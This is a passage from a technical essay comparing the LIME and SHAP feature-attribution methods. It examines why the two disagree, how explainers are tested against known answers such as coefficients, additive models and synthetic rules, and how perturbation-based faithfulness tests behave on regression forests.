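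Comparing the two formulas over the whole square of possible rows shows that the methods rank the features differently for 17.5% of them, including this one. They disagree this often even though the model has only two features and no interaction, the features are uncorrelated, and there is no sampling noise.

Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more bins if the exact value matters. Ten bins would give 50 and 33.3, which ranks the features in the same order as SHAP. With the bins switched off, LIME instead reports each coefficient times the feature's standard deviation. This gives 28.9 and 34.6 for every row, so x₂ always comes first.

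Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods differ, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) takes a similar view of neural networks, attributing most disagreement to how methods measure effects and less of it to the quality of their explanations. The linear example fits this view. A seller can still choose between the explanations by deciding which comparison is relevant, and someone asking about this particular house will usually want the one that uses its actual values. One of the two explanations can also be wrong because of too few samples or a bug.

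### Interactions and correlated data

*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) gives a more dramatic example, using a random forest trained to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The paper explains the forest's prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 96% chance of survival.

| | Age | Sex | Ticket class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.16 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
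| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 |

The signs are opposite for all three features. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that an interaction between age and class may be the reason. When they revealed the features one at a time, second class lowered the boy's predicted chance by 7 percentage points if it came before his age and raised it by 48 if it came after.

The interaction is real, but it may not explain why the signs differ. If LIME's values describe survival, being male raised the boy's chance of surviving and being two years old lowered it, which would be strange for this shipwreck. LIME may instead have explained the probability of death, in which case reversing its three signs to describe survival would make them match SHAP's. The two methods would still differ on whether age or sex mattered most. Opposite signs throughout an explanation of a classifier are a reason to check which class each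 program explained.

Gosiewska and Biecek also looked for interactions in 50 predictions from each of 28 data sets. By the counts in their tables, they found at least one in about half of the random forest explanations. (In the text, they give 71% across all four types of model, which is more than the tables support.) The search also gave false positives in about 15% of the explanations for boosted trees with a single split each, which can't contain interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlated features.

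Herbinger and colleagues try to remove such disagreements by dividing the data into regions with little interaction or dependence. Among large houses only, the house forest predicts 360 for new ones and 270 for old ones. The average is 315, so for a new one, age gets 45 whether the effect is pure, partial or full. Size gets nothing because it is now part of the baseline. The methods agree because the question is now narrower, and a seller can no longer learn from the explanation what the house's size was worth.

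For the same model, correlation between features can change SHAP's values without changing LIME's. When the four kinds of house were equally common, interventional SHAP gave 87.5 to size and 37.5 to age in Tree 1. When large houses tended to be newer, it gave 80 to size and 30 to age. LIME gave 158.3 to size and 58.3 to age in both cases, because it samples each feature separately, and half the houses were still large and half were still new.

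### How often do practitioners see disagreement?

In practice, different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost all the time, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

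Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is

$$\frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

where T_k(a) is the set of k features to which explanation a gives the largest attributions, ignoring sign. The linear model above shows how differently the measures can score the same pair of explanations.

| Measure | What it reports | Linear example, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
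| Feature agreement | share of the top k features in both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | the same, counting only features with matching signs | 1 |
| Rank agreement | the same, counting only features in matching positions | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, requiring both to match | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 0 |

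They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use a model's gradient. The two tabular data sets were COMPAS, with seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with twenty features of 1,000 loan applicants. All the models were classifiers. They chose sample sizes large enough for the attributions to stabilize, and KernelSHAP covered all 128 coalitions for COMPAS, so sampling noise can't explain much of what they found.

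For a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has more features to rank. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Forests have no useful gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP, of these methods, could explain them. They disagreed about as much on forests as on boosted trees.

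Feature agreement looked better than most of the other measures, but this means little on COMPAS, where the team compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least 60% of their entries, and two random ones share 71% on average.

LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, probably because each feature was a patch of the image that a program can keep or replace, so no bins were needed. But the methods disagreed severely on text, where words are also either present or absent, so the meaning of zero and one evidently explains only part of the disagreement.

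In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of their responses, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When KernelSHAP was one of the two disagreeing methods, they chose it 67% of the time. The most common reason for choosing a method was that it had better theory or a newer paper behind it (33%). The next was that its explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%), which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

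Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two proposed measuring something like faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore describes 12 people. That is weak evidence about the profession, but the answers are believable because no standard procedure existed for them to follow.

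### What happens when a column is rounded?

Storing the same data differently can also change the explanations. Patel (2026) tested this in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, using a random forest of 200 trees trained on US census data. The forest is a classifier, but Patel explained its predicted probability that a person earned more than $50,000, which SHAP and LIME treat like any other numerical output.

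Patel trained the forest once and kept it fixed. A rounding step then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin before the forest received it. This step had six versions, using 3, 5 or 10 bins with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions with each version and with the original ages. LIME's own binning was turned off because it would have grouped the ages even in the runs that used the original ones.

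KernelSHAP and LIME both sample at random, so their attributions change a little between runs even if nothing else does. The most useful part of the design is that it measures this noise floor. Patel ran KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times on the original data and measured how much the attribution for age changed. The table shows the median change caused by rounding, divided by this run-to-run change.

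| Bins for age | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its noise in all six versions, and LIME's did in two. Rounding could still have affected LIME where the ratio was below 1. Patel used the same random draws before and after rounding but different draws to measure the noise, so a real effect could be smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs. A user who compared one LIME report from before the rounding with one from after it couldn't tell such an effect from noise.

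LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, but it made only 5,000 calls to the forest, while KernelSHAP made up to 60,000 (1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each). Twelve times as many samples would cut LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5 and close most of the gap.

Rounding barely changed the feature rankings. For both methods, the median correlation between the rankings before and after rounding was at least 0.979, and the median explanation kept the same top three features. Two LIME runs on unchanged data agreed less, with a median correlation of 0.944. Rounding did change the sizes of the attributions, even though the forest's accuracy stayed almost the same, so someone who looked only at the top features would have missed the difference. With three equal-width bins, 94% of people had a large change in KernelSHAP's attribution for age without any change in their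 predicted class.

It would be easy to conclude that LIME is the more robust method, but Patel shows why that doesn't follow. If q is the rounding step, x the explained row and B the background data, then

$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \text{KernelSHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

KernelSHAP builds its rows by mixing values from x and B, and rounding the values before or after mixing gives the same rows. With three equal-width bins, the forest receives 29.2 as the age of everyone under 41.3. For a 40-year-old, KernelSHAP therefore explains the forest's prediction for someone aged 29.2, so its attribution for age should change.

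LIME has no such identity because it fits its surrogate to the unrounded ages. Patel offers three possible reasons for LIME's smaller response, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. First, LIME's intercept can absorb a change in the prediction, whereas SHAP has to divide the change among the features. Second, a straight line fitted across several bins smooths out the steps between them. Third, LIME's noise may hide an effect as large as KernelSHAP's.

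The first two fit the linear formulas. With binning turned off, LIME reports something close to a slope, and changing a 40-year-old's age to 29 moves that person far along the line but hardly changes its slope. The results come from one feature of one data set, so the ratios won't carry over to other forests, but the noise-floor check will, and it takes only a few extra runs.

### Agreement as evidence

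Matching results are reassuring, and most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed already ran several methods. How much a match should reassure us depends on what could have made the results differ.

Repeated runs of one method can differ only through random sampling, so their agreement shows only that the sample was large enough. With five bins, LIME gives a floor area of 150 square metres an attribution of zero, and would do so in every run. Patel notes that an explainer that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable. Repeating a method also doesn't reveal errors from anything that stays fixed between runs, such as a small set of background rows.

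Agreement between two methods is better evidence when they make different assumptions. If interventional and conditional SHAP give nearly the same attributions for a row, correlations between features have little effect on those attributions. Comparing LIME with interventional SHAP can't provide that check, because both methods combine the row's known values with other values that might never occur alongside them.

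The two trees from the discussion of unrealistic rows show how this can mislead. No houses in that example are both small and new, and the trees differ only in the price they predict for such a house. The attributions for the large, new house are below, with LIME at the same bandwidth as before (ν² = 1.5).

| | Tree 1: size | Tree 1: age | Other tree: size | Other tree: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
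| interventional SHAP | 75 | 35 | 25 | 85 |
| LIME | 148 | 58 | 52 | 142 |
| conditional SHAP | 45 | 65 | 45 | 65 |

LIME and interventional SHAP agree that size matters most in Tree 1 and age matters most in the other tree. The ranking differs only because the trees predict different prices for a small, new house. If the seller cares only about houses that exist, both methods are misleading about Tree 1, and because they agree, comparing them would not reveal this.

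## Can the explainers be tested on models whose workings are known?

LIME and SHAP can agree and both mislead, so comparing their explanations with known feature contributions would be a better test than comparing them with each other. Nobody knows the correct contributions for a forest of 500 deep trees. Rahnama (2023) describes this difficulty as a contradiction in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, because we wouldn't need an explainer for a model if we could read each feature's contribution off it. Researchers therefore test explainers on simpler cases, where they can work out the contributions in advance.

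Each kind of known answer depends on an assumption.

| Known answer | Assumption |
|---|---|
| features that people marked as important | the model reasons as people do |
| the rule that generated the data | the model learned that rule |
| a linear model's coefficients | an attribution is a sensitivity |
| coefficient × value | zero is the right reference value |
| the terms of an additive model | each term belongs to one feature, or there is a fair way to compare shared terms |

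Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) point out in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* that human annotations measure an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. The other reference answers can measure faithfulness, but they often identify different explanations as correct.

### Scoring against coefficients

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a library of data sets, models and scores for comparing explanation methods. One of its tests uses logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of the features. The weights serve as the true importances, and the test computes their rank correlation with each method's attributions. The table shows the average correlations for two data sets about borrowers.

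| Method | German Credit | HELOC |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.995 | 0.946 |
| gradient × value | 0.122 | 0.291 |
| SHAP | −0.001 | 0.291 |
| random numbers | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The test compares explanations with the model's coefficients, which measure how sensitive the model is to each feature. The gradient method scores exactly 1 because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients. LIME scores nearly as high because Agarwal and colleagues switched off its bins and sampled near the explained row, so it estimated the same slopes. SHAP does no better than random numbers on German Credit. It multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean, so even exact SHAP values would score poorly.

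On HELOC, SHAP has the same score as the method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value, so the SHAP program may have replaced missing features with zeros rather than averages. That would also lower its score on German Credit, where 20 features become 60 columns because each category gets its own yes-or-no column. At least 40 of these columns are zero for any applicant. If the replacement values are also zero, SHAP assigns those columns no contribution, but the test ranks all 60 by their coefficients.

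For the price model from the previous section, 100x₁ + 120x₂, the choice of known answer can decide which explainer scores better. For the row with x₁ = 0.99 and x₂ = 0.76, SHAP attributed 49 to x₁ and 31.2 to x₂. With binning turned off, LIME attributed 28.9 to x₁ and 34.6 to x₂.

| Known answer | x₁ | x₂ | Method that ranks them the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| coefficient | 100 | 120 | LIME |
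| coefficient × value | 99 | 91.2 | SHAP |
| coefficient × (value − mean) | 49 | 31.2 | SHAP |

With two features and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1. Under each known answer, one method therefore gets a perfect score on this row and the other gets the worst possible.

### Coefficient times value

Coefficients are also the same for every row, so they are an odd standard for local explanations. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) instead use each coefficient multiplied by the row's feature value as the standard. They compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance, which measures how much the output changes, on average, when one feature takes its values from other rows. Across 20 classification data sets, permutation importance came closest to the known answer by rank correlation, but LIME came closest by Euclidean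 distance and by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Data scaling also had a large effect, especially for logistic regression.

Scaling matters because coefficient × value depends on where zero is. Suppose a linear model adds 2 thousand dollars for each later year of construction. For a house from 2020, the year contributes 2 × 2020 = 4,040 thousand dollars. If the table stores the house's age in 2026 instead, the coefficient becomes −2 and the contribution becomes −2 × 6 = −12 thousand, although the model predicts the same price. SHAP's formula uses the value's difference from the mean, so if the average house is 40 years old, the contribution is 68 thousand either way. Standardising the data moves zero to the mean, so the two formulas then agree.

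*Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study, included linear regression. LIME and KernelSHAP explained the linear regression models faithfully but still failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes, another simple classifier.

The choice of similarity measure can also change which explainer scores best. Suppose SHAP's 43.75 for size and 38.75 for age are the known answer for the large, new house. One explainer reports 38 and 44, and another reports 90 and 5. The first is much closer in Euclidean distance (7.8 against 57.3) and has a higher cosine similarity (0.99 against 0.78), but only the second ranks the features correctly. Rahnama prefers rank correlation for tabular data because users usually see features sorted by importance. In a regression model, where attributions can be in dollars, the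 amounts matter too, and a seller would be better off with the first explanation.

### Additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer argue that coefficients are the wrong known answer for both LIME and SHAP. They use models of the form

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

where each term f_j depends on a subset D_j of the features and can have any shape. The value of a term for the explained row is its true contribution.

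Before comparing, they convert each method's output into the same kind of quantity. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average, so they add the term's average back. They treat LIME's coefficient as a slope per standard deviation, which is correct only with the bins off, so they divide it by the standard deviation and multiply by the feature's value. In the price model, this gives

$$\text{SHAP: } 49 + 50 = 99 \qquad \text{LIME: } \frac{28.9}{0.289} \times 0.99 = 99$$

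for x₁, and both methods give 91.2 for x₂. These are exactly the terms of the model, so the two methods no longer disagree.

The conversion is less fair to LIME when a term is curved. If the model contains the term x² and x is 3, the term's true contribution is 9. The exact slope at that point is 6, and multiplying it by the value of x gives 18, so LIME would score lower even if it had estimated the slope perfectly.

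Some terms depend on several features, while LIME and SHAP report one number per feature, so Carmichael and Scheirer put overlapping terms and features into groups and compare only the group totals. This favours SHAP, because Shapley values are additive and exact interventional SHAP therefore always gets every group total right. In the house forest, size and age form a single group, so any split of the 82.5 between them would score equally well. A separate score for how finely the groups match can be used to detect this problem. For the house forest it would be 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

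*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), an earlier and fuller version of this work, describes the tests on synthetic models. The researchers generated 2,000 formulas and drew each feature independently between −1 and 1. SHAP could explain 91% of the formulas and LIME only 39%. Some failures occurred because the explainers tried values for which a formula is undefined, such as the logarithm of a negative number. For the formulas they could explain, errors generally grew with the number of features and interactions, and SHAP had the smallest errors. The larger formulas that LIME could explain were simple ones, which made it appear to improve with more features. Since exact SHAP can't fail this test, SHAP's errors presumably came from sampling or other approximations.

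They also explained models trained on real data, including two regression models for Boston house prices. The table gives the average cosine distance from the known answer, where 0 means the same direction, 1 a right angle and 2 the opposite direction.

| Method | Smooth additive model | Additive neural network |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| conditional SHAP | 0.111 | 0.209 |
| LIME | 0.709 | 0.182 |

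Conditional SHAP, in the version by Aas and colleagues, may have scored worse than KernelSHAP here because it estimates a different quantity. On the synthetic formulas, though, the features were independent, so both methods were estimating the same quantity. Conditional SHAP's larger errors there probably came from estimating the conditional distributions.

LIME's errors could mislead someone checking how a model uses race. One column in the Boston data is derived from the share of Black residents in each town. KernelSHAP recovered this column's effect on the neural network's predictions with a normalised error of 0.13. LIME had an error of 3.04 and captured little more than the average contribution.

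### Data generated from a known rule

Synthetic data lets researchers test explainers on forests and other complex models. They choose a rule, generate outcomes from it, train a model on the data and compare the explanations with the rule. But the model may not have learned the rule. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends only on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model could use C and D instead and still be very accurate. When the attributions don't match the rule, we can't tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault, which Rahnama calls the blame problem.

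The two trees that disagree only about small, new houses, which are absent from their data, are an extreme case. Suppose Tree 1 is the rule and a training program happens to learn the other tree. Interventional SHAP correctly gives size 25 and age 85 for the learned tree, but it gives size 75 and age 35 for the rule. The test would therefore count a correct explanation of the learned tree as wrong.

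Agarwal and colleagues try to avoid the problem by generating data in well-separated clusters, with independent features and a different set of relevant features in each cluster. They prove that the most accurate possible model must use the right features. Real models are less accurate than that, and on these data their logistic regression was right for 82% of test rows and their neural network for 90%. Rahnama also objects that a model may use a feature to tell the clusters apart even if it has no effect on outcomes within a cluster, in which case the known answer leaves out a feature that the model uses.

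### A test on trees and forests

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, ran a test of this kind on decision trees and random forests. They generated 24 data sets with two features, X₁ and X₂, one for each combination of two rules, four levels of correlation and three levels of noise. Under the XOR rule, the outcome is 1 if exactly one of the features counts as true. Under the NOT rule, the outcome is the reverse of X₁, and X₂ is irrelevant. The noise flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the outcomes.

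They report that LIME assigned too much importance to the irrelevant feature, and they advise against using it on data with irrelevant variables. The SHAP methods agreed closely with one another but were the least consistent with the known answer.

That known answer is hard to defend. Under the NOT rule, Ayad and colleagues set X₂'s true importance equal to its correlation with X₁. At a correlation of 0.9, X₂ therefore has a true importance of 0.9, although the decision tree trained on the noise-free data didn't use it. An explainer that correctly gave X₂ zero would score worse than one that gave it credit for the correlation. This standard also weakens the criticism of LIME, since X₂ counts as irrelevant only when the correlation is zero.

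For noisy data, they multiply each feature's true importance by the share of flipped outcomes. Under the XOR rule, each feature then has an importance of 0.5 without noise, 0.125 with 25% noise and 0.25 with 50% noise. Importance therefore doubles between 25% and 50% noise, even though the outcomes are completely random at 50%. They also rescale the attributions to add up to one. Rescaling the true importances in the same way would cancel the multiplier, but X₂ would still get credit for correlation.

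Equal importances for the two XOR features are reasonable for the data set as a whole but not for every row. Suppose that X₁ is true in 30% of rows and X₂, independently, in 70%. When both are true, SHAP gives −0.49 to X₁ and −0.09 to X₂, because X₁ is true less often. The features' different averages could partly explain why SHAP seemed to favour one of them.

Some of LIME's apparent errors may also have come from the models. With half the outcomes flipped, the trees trained under the NOT rule did use X₂, with an importance between 0.31 and 1, so an explainer that gave X₂ credit would have described those trees correctly. The study is therefore weak evidence about which explainer is more faithful, but it does show that their outputs differ even on very small trees.

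### A glass-box model of heart attacks

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) avoid the blame problem by taking the known answer from the model itself. They trained an explainable boosting machine on health survey data from 442,067 people in the United States to predict whether someone has had a heart attack. This glass-box model is a sum of terms for single features and selected pairs, so its importances can be read directly. They then used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the same model.

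Kendall's τ is 1 if every pair of features is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. KernelSHAP's τ rose from 0.724 with 25 samples to 0.870 with 500. If there were no ties, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 86% to 94%. LIME's τ stayed near 0.626, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it had. Its overlap score of 0.45 for the ten most important features means it found about six of them.

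All these scores are for global rankings. The researchers appear to have combined the explanations for individual survey respondents into one ranking, so errors in individual explanations could cancel out. A good score therefore doesn't show that the explanation for any one person was right.

Random errors would shrink with more samples, so LIME's lack of improvement suggests that it converges to a different ranking from the model's own. KernelSHAP might not reach 1 either, because SHAP divides interactions among the features, while the glass-box model has separate terms for interactions.

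The study also compared TreeSHAP's explanations of a boosted-tree model with the glass-box model's importances. Agreement levelled off at 0.884, even with 10,000 samples. It is again unclear whether the explainer caused the remaining disagreement, since the two models may rely on the features differently.

### Do the results carry over to a forest?

These tests mostly use models that are easy to understand, although explainers are meant for models that aren't. Rahnama considers interpretable models the most reasonable source of known answers, but warns that success on them may not carry over to complex models. Carmichael and Scheirer likewise say that their test can identify poor explainers but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models. They also argue that an explainer that fails on additive models shouldn't be expected to do well on more complex ones. That is reasonable if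 the explainer is meant to compute the known answer, but SHAP isn't meant to compute coefficients, so the argument doesn't apply to its low scores against them.

Passing a test on an additive model is little evidence that an explainer handles interactions well, because an additive model has none. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) found in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that global explanation methods differ in how they treat the non-additive parts of a model. Local methods can differ in the same way. Suppose an additive model prices a house at 220, plus 50 if it is large and 40 if it is new. A large, new house would be priced at 310, which is 45 above the average, and SHAP would attribute 25 of the 45 to size and 20 to age.

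The rule that always reveals size before age would also give 25 and 20 on this additive model, although it gives different values from SHAP on the house forest. No test on additive models could distinguish the two methods. Carmichael and Scheirer's comparison of group totals couldn't distinguish them either, even on the house forest.

Testing on models with some interactions helps, but it can still miss errors that arise only when more features interact. KernelSHAP with paired sampling would show no sampling error on a regression model built from single features and pairs. The same program could make errors on a forest whose paths contain ten splits, where up to ten features can interact.

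Direct evidence is especially scarce for regression forests. Agarwal, Ayad, Bin Tareaf and their colleagues all tested classifiers, and the Boston results come from additive models. A user can check KernelSHAP's output for a forest exactly by comparing it with interventional TreeSHAP's, using the same background data, but this checks only the computation. To find out whether the values describe the behaviour that matters, the user has to test the explanation on the forest itself, for example by changing the inputs and observing the predictions.

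## Can an explanation be tested by changing the input?

Anyone who can run a random forest can change an input and see how the prediction changes. If an explanation attributes more to size than to age, replacing the size should change the predicted price more than replacing the age. Perturbation tests score explanations by how well they meet this expectation. The tests don't require a known correct explanation, so they work even on a forest of 500 deep trees.

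For the large, new house, replacing the size with values from the background data lowers the average prediction from 360 to 310. Replacing the age instead lowers it to 315. The drop is larger for size, which SHAP and LIME both rank first, so both pass this simple check. Other changes to the same house give different results.

### The main tests

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that eight published tests differ only in which changes they make to the input, how they judge the model's response and how they combine the results.

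A deletion curve plots the prediction as a program replaces features one after another, starting with the largest attribution. One common score is the area over this curve:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S_k})\bigr]$$

Here S_k is the set of the k features with the largest attributions, x_{∖S_k} is the explained row with those features replaced, and L is the number of steps. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should fall early, so a larger area is better. For the large, new house, replacing size first gives an area of (0 + 50 + 82.5)/3 = 44.2, and replacing age first gives 42.5.

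An insertion curve starts with every feature replaced and restores them in order of attribution. Its score is the average prediction along the way:

$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{S_k})$$

where x with the superscript S_k keeps only those k features. Restoring size first gives (277.5 + 315 + 360)/3 = 317.5, against 315.8 for restoring age first. Both curves depend only on the order of the features, so attributions of 1,000 and 1 would score as well as SHAP's 43.75 and 38.75.

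Faithfulness correlation also takes the amounts into account. A program replaces many random subsets S of the same size and computes

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

Doubling every attribution leaves a correlation unchanged, so LIME loses nothing for attributions nearly twice as large as SHAP's.

Infidelity does penalise the wrong scale. It is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict the change in output:

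$$\text{INFD} = E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where I is the amount subtracted from each input. Since the formula multiplies an attribution by the size of the change, it treats the attribution as a slope. Suppose each square metre adds 1.5 thousand dollars, and a house's floor area has a SHAP attribution of 60 thousand. If a test removes 10 square metres, the formula predicts a fall of 600 thousand dollars, but the actual fall is 15 thousand.

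Infidelity can test contributions if each feature is coded as 1 for the row's own value and 0 for the replacement. A lower score is better. The table shows the scores for the large, new house when a program replaces one feature at a time.

| Explanation | Size | Age | Infidelity, background averages | Infidelity, small, old house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 43.75 | 38.75 | 39 | 2,895 |
| LIME | 79.1 | 69.1 | 714 | 437 |
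| effect of replacing each feature alone | 50 | 45 | 0 | 2,263 |

SHAP does much better than LIME when the test replaces features with background averages, and much worse when it replaces them with the values of a small, old house. Part of this reversal is because the SHAP values use a different reference from the second test. Recomputing them against the small, old house gives SHAP values of 75 and 65 and an infidelity of 625, which is still worse than LIME's.

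Surrogate fit measures how closely a linear surrogate g matches the model on sampled rows z with weights π:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

where f̄ is the weighted average prediction. LIME's surrogate scores 0.95 for the large, new house. If the samples are so close to a house that the forest predicts the same price for all of them, a surrogate with every coefficient at zero matches them perfectly, and R² is undefined because the denominator is zero.

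### What changes in regression

Researchers designed most of these tests for classifiers, where replacing features that support the predicted class should lower its probability. When a model predicts a price instead, replacing important features can raise or lower the prediction.

For the small, old house, which has a predicted price of 220, SHAP attributes −31.25 to size and −26.25 to age. Replacing its size raises the average prediction by 25, and replacing its age raises it by 20. A deletion curve that starts with the largest signed attribution would start with age, because −26.25 is greater than −31.25, even though size lowered the predicted price more.

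Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) present *BEExAI*, a software library for scoring explanations on tabular data. For regression, they take the absolute value of each attribution and, in most of their faithfulness tests, of each change in the prediction. They reason that positive and negative contributions both help move the prediction to its final value, so the largest ones matter most whatever their sign.

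They illustrate this with a model of diamond prices. When they removed features in order of raw attribution, the score changed sharply at first, hardly at all in the middle, and sharply again at the end, when they removed the features with large negative attributions. When they ordered the features by absolute attribution instead, the effect was largest for the first features and then shrank.

Because the test uses absolute values, reversing every sign in an explanation doesn't change its score. Absolute values also hide cancellation between attributions. For the small, new house, SHAP attributes −43.75 to size and 26.25 to age. The signed attributions add up to −17.5, and replacing both features changes the prediction by the same amount, 17.5, but the absolute attributions add up to 70. Faithfulness correlation could avoid this problem by comparing signed attributions with signed changes,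 although Sithakoul and colleagues use absolute values there too.

Shanklin and colleagues analyse only outputs with a preferred direction. They note that applying the signed tests to other regression problems would require specifying which changes support the explanation. One way to do this is to use a reference value, such as the average house price. If a house's predicted price is above the average, a fall in the prediction supports its positive attributions, and if it is below, a rise supports its negative ones.

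The tests also need replacement values. Sithakoul and colleagues use zero in their benchmark. They consider it most appropriate for neural networks because it tends to produce a prediction near zero. That reason doesn't apply to trees, where a floor area of zero sends a house down the branch for small houses.

### The size and kind of change

A forest's predictions are constant between splits, so the result of a test depends heavily on how much the test changes a feature. Suppose "large" means more than 120 square metres and "new" means less than ten years old. The house whose prediction we want to explain is 160 square metres and nine years old. In the data, the standard deviation is 50 square metres for size and 20 years for age.

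| Change to one feature | Effect of changing size | Effect of changing age | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| add one square metre or one month | 0 | 0 | neither |
| add random noise (a tenth of a standard deviation) | 0 | −28 | age |
| add one standard deviation | 0 | −90 | age |
| use background values | −50 | −45 | size |
| use the values of a small, old house | −100 | −90 | size |

The noise has a standard deviation of 5 square metres for size and two years for age. It almost never removes the 40 square metres needed to make the house small. About 31% of the time, it adds at least a year, which makes the house old, so the average drop is 0.31 × 90 ≈ 28.

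Direction matters as well. Adding 50 square metres to a large house has no effect, but subtracting 50 lowers the prediction by 100.

Each row correctly measures the same forest's behaviour. A seller who wants to know whether the valuation will hold after another year on the market needs the effect of a small change in age, while one who wants to know why the house is worth more than average needs the background values. Someone who judged SHAP only by the noise test would conclude that it ranked the features wrongly, even though it correctly answered the second question.

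### Rows that do not exist

Perturbation tests also run the model on rows that may be impossible. In the earlier example of a housing market, 40% of houses are large and new, 10% are large and old, 50% are small and old, and none are small and new. Tree 1 and the other tree that fits this market differ only in the price they predict for a small, new house.

Both trees predict 400 for a large, new house. Replacing its size with background values lowers Tree 1's average prediction by 100 but doesn't change Tree 2's. Replacing its age lowers both averages by 60. The test therefore ranks size first in Tree 1 and age first in Tree 2. SHAP and LIME gave the same rankings for the same reason, so the test isn't an independent check on them here. Explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs can also be manipulated.

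A test can avoid these rows by imputation, which draws replacement values that fit the remaining features. Every new house in this market is large, so replacing the size this way changes neither tree's prediction. Replacing the age lowers both predictions by 20.

Imputation also has a drawback, which Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge. It favours explanations that give credit to correlated features. If large houses tend to be newer, for example, an insertion test with imputation would penalise an explanation of Tree 2 for assigning zero to size, even though Tree 2 never uses size. Choosing replacement values for a test therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing between conditional and interventional SHAP.

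### Tests that share a method's logic

A method can score well on a test because the two make the same calculation. An explainer that gave 50 for size and 45 for age, the effects of replacing each feature alone, would get a perfect infidelity score on the house forest if the test used the same background values. That score would show only that the explainer and the test compute the same thing.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME and KernelSHAP with feature ablation on 32 classification data sets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and reports the change in the output. One of their faithfulness tests also perturbs features, then compares the resulting changes in output with the attributions on a scale from −1 to 1. Feature ablation often scored between 0.98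 and 1 on this test, and Pereira and colleagues suggest this is because the method and the test work in similar ways.

SHAP has the same advantage in tests that replace features with values from its own background data. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant. They tested lists of reasons with a variant of faithfulness correlation, in which the Shapley kernel set how often each group of features was replaced. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this test always ranks lists of the same length by their average Shapley value, so no list of that length can score higher than one chosen by Shapley value.

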